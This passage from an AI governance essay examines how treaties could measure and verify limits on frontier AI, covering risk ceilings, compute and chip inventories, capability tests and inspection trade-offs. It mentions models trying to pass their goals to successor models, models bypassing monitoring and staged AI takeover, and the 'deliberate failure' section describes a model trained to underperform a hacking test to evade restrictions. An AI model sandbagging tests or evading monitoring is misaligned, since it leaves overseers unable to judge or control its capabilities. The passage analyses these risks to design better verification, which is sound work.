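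The group admits that even 1% is enormous. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that could destroy the aircraft. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, which is nearly 14,000 times as high, and the outcome is far worse. The group defends the figure by arguing that getting down to 1% may already be extremely difficult when AI is changing so fast.

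#### Rewards for safer methods

A limit on chips or operations does not reward a company for being careful, but a ceiling on estimated risk does, because safer methods let the company do more before it reaches the ceiling. For example, competitors would have a reason to agree on algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because that would lower each company's estimated risk. A company could also gain from keeping a model's reasoning readable by people, paying for constant monitoring, or giving a named person the power to withdraw a suspicious model.

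A risk ceiling also responds to events. If a company catches its model trying to give the next model its own goals, the ceiling would push the company to take the model out of service until it had fixed the problem, whereas a cap on research computing would require no particular response. When a company can show that a step is safe, it may go ahead quickly, which leaves more time later for safety research with capable AIs.

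The estimate would still miss some dangers. A company might keep its own monthly risk low while competitors steal or distil its models and use them carelessly. The company would also have little reason to fund safety research that produces benefits only after several years.

#### Whose estimate?

Suppose five assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The average is 1.4%, which is over the 1% ceiling, but the median is only 0.5%. If an assessor who agreed with the median replaced the most worried one, the average would drop to about 0.5%, although nothing at the company had changed. The choice of assessors and the method of combining their estimates would therefore matter at least as much as the choice of ceiling.

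Disagreement on that scale is likely. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Existing outside assessments don't resolve the disagreement either, since METR's reports on the risks at several companies lack the numerical estimates that a ceiling would require.

Assessors would learn slowly from experience, because they would have far fewer observations than aviation regulators, who can learn from millions of flights. If three companies each carried a true risk of 1% a month, there would be a 49% chance of two years passing without a catastrophe. At a true risk of 0.1%, the chance would be 93%. Two years without a catastrophe would therefore be less than twice as likely at the lower risk, which makes them weak evidence that the risk is ten times lower.

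Assessors also have to agree on which event they are estimating the probability of. A takeover would probably happen in steps, and the AI Futures Project gives examples of early and late ones. A late step, such as a billion deaths, is clear, but governments may have lost the power to act long before then. An early step, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, leaves time to respond but is vaguer and harder to agree on. The group would prefer several risk ceilings for different degrees of disaster.

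Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and the group doubts that it would be easy to build an institution that can resist this pressure. A hostile official might also press the assessors to find a company's models unsafe, to punish the company. The group warns that a badly run risk ceiling could also displace cruder limits that are harder to manipulate.

A government could start by collecting risk estimates without setting a limit on the estimated risk. Assessors would also forecast smaller events, such as how often a company's models will try to bypass its monitoring in the next three months, and publish how accurate their forecasts were. This would show which assessors predict ordinary incidents well, but the government would still have to trust that they can also predict an AI takeover.

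## Combining units and writing the counting rules

Two rival governments could count each other's chips fairly well, but they would learn little about the danger from the count. If they estimated the danger directly, they would have no way to settle whose estimate was right. They can avoid choosing between chips and danger estimates by using more than one unit, as New START did by capping launchers along with warheads. The table rates each unit for an agreement between governments that don't trust each other.

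| Unit | Measurability | Resistance to gaming | Relation to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | Good, and early | Fair: small hidden fleets | Weak: the same chips do more each year |
| Megawatts | Good for large sites only | Fair: better chips on the same power | Weak |
| Training compute | Fair: inspectors need logs | Fair: distillation | Fair as a filter, but it dates quickly |
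| Models and versions | Good for a listed file, poor for unlisted ones | Poor: merging and renaming | Weak as a number |
| Running copies | Poor: no stable definition | Poor: fewer, faster copies | Fair for job losses, weak for pandemics |
| Weighted chip-hours | Fair with auditors inside | Fair: research disguised as customer work | Fair for the speed of research |
| Agent actions | Poor: the owner holds the log | Fair: scripts that bundle actions | Weak in total, good for named severe actions |
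| Capability scores | Fair, but late | Fair: deliberate failure | Good while the test is hard enough |
| Estimated risk | Poor: assessors disagree widely | Poor: choice of assessors | Best in principle |
| A developer's spending | Good for companies, poor for secret state projects | Fair: split companies | Weak: misses small, strong developers |

### The order of drafting

Each decision below depends on the ones before it.

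1. Fix the purpose in a sentence that names the event to prevent. The think tank behind Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) advised the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from AI, as distinct from commercial competition. It suggested a narrow definition that they could widen later.
2. Choose as the main unit the one closest to that event that the other side can still check in time.
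3. Find the cheapest way around the main unit, and add a second unit that still registers the result. Distillation keeps training compute low, but the student model still does well on tests, so a capability test is a good partner for a compute limit. Megawatts are a poor partner for chips, because a better algorithm gets around both.
4. Write a default charge for whatever inspectors can't observe.
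5. Set the measurement method. This includes the number format for chip speeds, the records that count as evidence, the error the parties will accept, and who decides when two measurements disagree.
6. Set the dates for revision, and say who may revise what.

### Default charges

A default charge is the number of units that a rule assigns to something nobody could observe. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and its logs account for 95% of their time over 30 days. The rule could treat the missing 5% as training at the chips' full 16-bit speed:

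5,000 chips × 2.59 × 10^6 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This default charge is probably two or three times what the chips could have achieved in practice, but the owner can remove it by producing the missing logs. Setting the default high therefore encourages good records and avoids rewarding owners who lose them.

The same idea works for models. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers letting chips run only certain models. Scher suggests listing approved models rather than forbidden ones, because testers can't yet show that a model lacks an ability. Any model not on the list then counts as dangerous.

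A default can also let a government keep a site secret in exchange for a known deduction from its compute allowance. If a defence ministry refuses to open a site with 20,000 H100s, the agreement can assume that the site trains models around the clock and subtract 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP a month from the country's total. The other side doesn't learn what the site does, but the deduction is within a factor of two of the worst case, in which the site trains with 8-bit numbers. This only works if the agreement sets a national total, because a trigger on individual runs doesn't include an allowance that the parties could reduce.

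### Revision clauses

The yearly review in California's SB 53 has to favour tests that are simple to apply, but it only produces recommendations, and the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them.

Two governments face a harder problem because either can block a change, so the agreement has to say what happens if they fail to agree. If the number stays the same, better algorithms loosen the limit every year, which suits whichever government wants a looser rule. If the number instead falls on a schedule unless both governments decide otherwise, the government that wants a looser rule has to persuade the other. A falling schedule suits a trigger better than a ceiling, because an error in a trigger does less harm.

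Separating technical changes from political ones also helps. A joint technical body could have 30 days to add each new chip to the table of H100-equivalents, while the governments keep control of the limits.

### Testing the developer first

Most organisations that use AI will never come near a limit, and a test of the whole developer can exempt them before anyone counts operations. SB 53 uses a $500 million revenue test to exempt smaller developers from its heaviest duties. The test includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A laboratory with $100 million in sales therefore counts as large if its parent company earns $5 billion.

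In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose making such a test the main trigger for regulation. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that leading companies change more slowly than leading models, so lawmakers would have to revise the test less often. They also point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below the usual compute thresholds.

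A developer test also avoids having to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. A covered company could report regularly on major new abilities it had found in any of its models. The report could cover dangers that arise from combining models, such as a capable agent without knowledge of pathogens working with a weaker model that has it. Regulation based on spending also gives companies no reason to avoid looking for dangerous properties, whereas a law that applied only to models known to have those properties would.

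*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns against generic developer-level thresholds because small organisations, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and possibly risky models. It adds that such thresholds may cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending excludes those companies but still misses the small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier.

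A company could also split itself up to stay below the threshold. One reply is that courts and regulators already combine related companies in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that any such attempt would be obvious with so few leading developers. That is convincing for companies, but a military laboratory has no revenue and may have a secret budget, so a treaty would do better to filter organisations by the number of chips they control. In either case, the filter should determine who has to keep records, and should never exempt a model that has already failed a safety test.

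### What inspections give away

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that no technical expert had worked out either number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

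Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why governments make so few of these agreements, because a government could always let inspectors in. The obstacle is that access which reassures one side may also show it how to attack the other. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal without inspectors is possible if:

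[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that fails. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which a cheater loses if caught. G is the gain from arming successfully relative to being punished for cheating, and k is the cost of trying.

With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50, k = 0.5 and τ = 0.3, the left side is 3.7 and the right side is 4.5, so the inspected state does better by cheating. If inspectors raise τ to 0.5, the left side becomes 5.5 and the state does better by complying. But the inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war, and if they learn too much, the inspected state is safer without a deal.

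If G were 110, even certain detection would not be enough, because the left side can't exceed 10 and the right side would be 10.5. Daley similarly argues that a government has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several periods. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

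*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. If forbidden work looks much like permitted work, inspectors need more access, and if the two share a building, inspectors see more information unrelated to the inspection. The paper concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but controls on superintelligence could work even with an imperfect trade-off between access and secrecy.

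#### A loop of demands

Daley describes how these problems can make each other worse. A government that fears what a rival could infer from its records hands over fewer of them. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the added doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and revives the original fear. Better AI makes this cycle worse because analysts can combine even a narrow report with satellite images, hiring data and published papers, and can reanalyze stored data later with better tools.

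How much inspectors learn depends on the unit:

- From a chip inventory, they learn where a country's computing power is and how quickly it could mobilise it.
- Regular totals of training compute reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments. If inspectors rerun part of the training, they also see the method.
- A list of model fingerprints reveals how many files a company has and when it made them, but nothing about the weights.
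- Records of chip-hours by purpose show how a company divides its resources between products and research.
- Logs of agents' actions contain customers' private business.
- A capability test shows a rival what a model can do, and possibly how to get it to do something dangerous.
- A risk assessment may require access to almost everything, including the company's security weaknesses.

Counting units closer to the harm therefore mostly means giving up more secrecy. Fingerprints are the main exception. Running copies fit the pattern, because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that checking some property of every copy would probably require substantial access to data centres.

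Daley's main remedy is to design each check so that it gives inspectors the answer they need without revealing secrets, and to let the inspected side see what the inspectors collected and kept. A device might report only that a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, without giving the total. Such tools are immature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier cryptographic proofs of AI computations do not hide the model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. Of the experts consulted for the United Nations brief, the most optimistic expected verification built into chips to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

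AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that nobody has to wait for such tools because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's laboratories, with read-only access to code, messages and computing records. It argues that although the inspectors would learn trade secrets, governments can already steal most of these through spies and hacking. It also points out that Russian and American inspectors counted each other's warheads for over two decades.

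The comparison with warheads is weak because an inspector who can read a laboratory's code learns much of what its rivals want to know, while counting the re-entry vehicles on a missile did not teach an inspector how to build one. The proposal therefore depends on the claim about theft. If that claim is right, admitting inspectors adds little risk today, but the added risk will grow as companies improve their security.

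A right to inspect also does little if governments are unwilling to use it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever done so, probably in part because a demand amounts to an accusation. A fixed number of routine visits each year, as under New START, avoids that problem.

### What no unit counts

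A developer can improve its models without using more chips, operations or copies, by having a better idea. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. A single eight-chip server can perform 10^21 FLOP in less than four days at 40% utilisation. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such servers.

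Many methods that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a large cluster to test them. This makes some new methods easier to notice. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. A secret project could still develop a method on a few chips, but could not apply that method on the large clusters. These checks would expose a company's most valuable knowledge, so Scher would have AI read the code and report only possible violations.

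The paper lists 28 possible ways to verify a ban on certain AI research, including interviews, search warrants and sting operations. According to the paper, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the most effective against secret projects. Rewards could be modeled on those of the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is few enough to watch.

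Scher also guesses that making such research illegal would cut the effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would reduce the yearly gain in training efficiency from threefold to about 12%, and a fixed compute limit would stay meaningful for much longer. But both the guess and the assumption of proportionality are speculative. Once AI can do the research itself, a secret project may need only chips and no staff who could report it. Scher also warns that governments could misuse these methods for political repression, which is a strong reason to keep any list of banned research short.

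### A two-state agreement

Suppose State A has 5 million H100-equivalents and State B has 500,000. Both fear a surprise from a model that could disable their power grids or banks. They want early warning of large training runs, and a test before anyone uses a model widely. They agree on these rules:

| Part | Rule | Default charge |
|---|---|---|
| Developer filter | Groups that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, or control over 20,000 H100-equivalents, must keep records for inspectors | A group that hides its accounts is covered |
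| Chip inventory | Register every site above 1,000 H100-equivalents; each state may have at most 5,000 unaccounted for | A missing or broken chip counts as working |
| Training trigger | Give 30 days' notice of any run above 10^25 FLOP, adding up all sites and any earlier weights | Unexplained chip time counts as training at full speed |
| Capability test | A joint team tests each covered developer's models before wider use; a score above 70 on a set of hacking tasks restricts a model to defensive work | An untested student model gets its teacher's score |

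"Wider use" means release outside the company, or running the model on more than 200 H100-equivalents for anything except training and testing. 200 chips can run 4,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each, using the earlier assumption of 1,000 tokens per second per chip. OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem would have needed about 410 chips, so it would have required a test first.

The inventory allows both states 5,000 missing chips each, which is 0.1% of State A's stock and 1% of State B's. If each state could lose track of 1% instead, State A would have 50,000 uncounted chips, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in six days rather than the 59 days that 5,000 chips would take. State A may still complain that it has to keep records ten times as accurate as State B's.

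The table shows how each part performs against four evasions. The developer filter does not appear because it only decides whose records the inspectors see.

| Evasion | Chip inventory | Training trigger | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Run split over sites | Helps at registered sites | Catches it at registered sites | Catches the model only if its owner submits it |
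| More efficient algorithm | Misses it | Misses it until revision | Catches it, but late |
| Deliberate failure on the test | Misses it | Gives a reason for suspicion | Catches it if testers have correct examples |

#### The distilled model

A company in State A trains a teacher model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and gives notice. The teacher scores 82, so the company may use it only for defence. The company then distils it into a student, for a total of 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which requires no notice. Inspectors see registered chips doing ordinary work. But the company must have the student tested before wider use, and the student scores 76. If the company refuses the test, the student receives its teacher's score of 82 by default, and the same restrictions apply.

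The filter exempts a small company that spends $50 million a year. Such a company might collect the teacher model's answers through customers who use the teacher for defence, train a student model on them and publish the weights. Nobody would have to test the student. The states could require a test before anyone publishes weights, but that would also cover hundreds of harmless models.

#### The split run

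A company splits a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP equally among five registered sites. Each site logs 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the trigger. The rule adds the five amounts because the sites train the same weights, and inspectors can find the connection between the sites in records of chip time and network traffic.

Five unregistered sites with 900 H100s each, however, could together finish the run in about six and a half months, or longer if the links between them are slow. The inventory would show 4,500 missing chips, which is within the permitted 5,000. If a government is behind the scheme, it won't submit the model for testing either, so nothing in the agreement would detect the run. Only a human source or a smaller allowance for missing chips would help.

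The company could also rent 20,000 H100s in a country outside the agreement and finish in 44 days. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in an oversight system. That would give other countries a reason to join but would not affect chips they already own.

#### The more efficient algorithm

A year later, better methods have reduced the compute needed to match the teacher's abilities to 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A company can now train an equally capable model without giving notice or breaking any rule. The capability test still catches the model before wider use, but State B no longer gets early warning.

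A revision clause that lowers the trigger to 3.3 × 10^24 restores the warning, but 5,000 hidden chips could then reach the trigger in 20 days rather than 59. To keep the same margin, the states would also have to cut the allowance for missing chips to about 1,700. Many drafters would probably revise the trigger but forget to change this allowance. Any yearly revision schedule would also be too slow for a sudden tenfold improvement.

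#### The deliberate failure

The company trains another model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and teaches it to fail the hacking tasks. It scores 48. Other models with similar training compute score between 75 and 85, so the testers have reason to look harder. They train the model briefly on correct solutions, and its score rises to 79. The testers could estimate what score to expect from the training record, even though the record did not measure the danger.

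That clue disappears if the company uses a secret training method and also has the model score low on purpose. The states would expect a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP to score about 50, so a deliberate score of 48 looks normal. Further training may not help with the hardest tasks, and Scher notes that nobody can yet set an upper bound on what a model can do. This combination could get past every part of the agreement. The states' best remaining chances of detecting it are a review of the training code and a report from an employee.

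### What to do first

The main proposals for slowing AI differ on how much of this has to be ready before anyone accepts a limit. The Institute for Progress would build the measuring tools first. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how others use AI chips. Without better tools, it argues, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres, so "pacing" might simply mean pausing. It proposes test clusters, a pilot data centre and a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating unnoticed or for proving that another team cheated.

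The AI Futures Project would start with limits inside the United States. Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distil and fewer advances to steal, and China might adopt similar rules. Even if it did not, American regulators would gain experience for a later treaty. The group also warns that an international slowdown could leave a lot of computing power unused for research, which might make progress very fast if the agreement collapsed.

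In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, Albert Wenger proposes negotiating a coarse cap on new data-centre gigawatts now. He argues that AI companies would benefit too, because customers will need years to make full use of current models while the cost of racing keeps rising. He accepts that a slowdown would probably make the stock market fall, but prefers a managed fall now to a larger one later.

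The US government has so far shown little interest in a joint limit. The Center for American Progress reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center suggests, optimistically, that Chinese cooperation could change this position.

Each proposal has a drawback. Waiting for good tools could take years, and models would keep improving in the meantime. A domestic limit restrains only one country. A coarse cap negotiated in a hurry would probably favour whichever side has the better chips. But the parts of an agreement can start at different times. Each government can impose a training trigger on its own companies by law, and both can develop a joint test while they negotiate.

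The chip inventory is the most urgent part, because inspectors will struggle to trace chips sold before a register exists. At the recent rate of growth, they will have about 11 times as many H100-equivalents to find if the register starts in two years instead of now.
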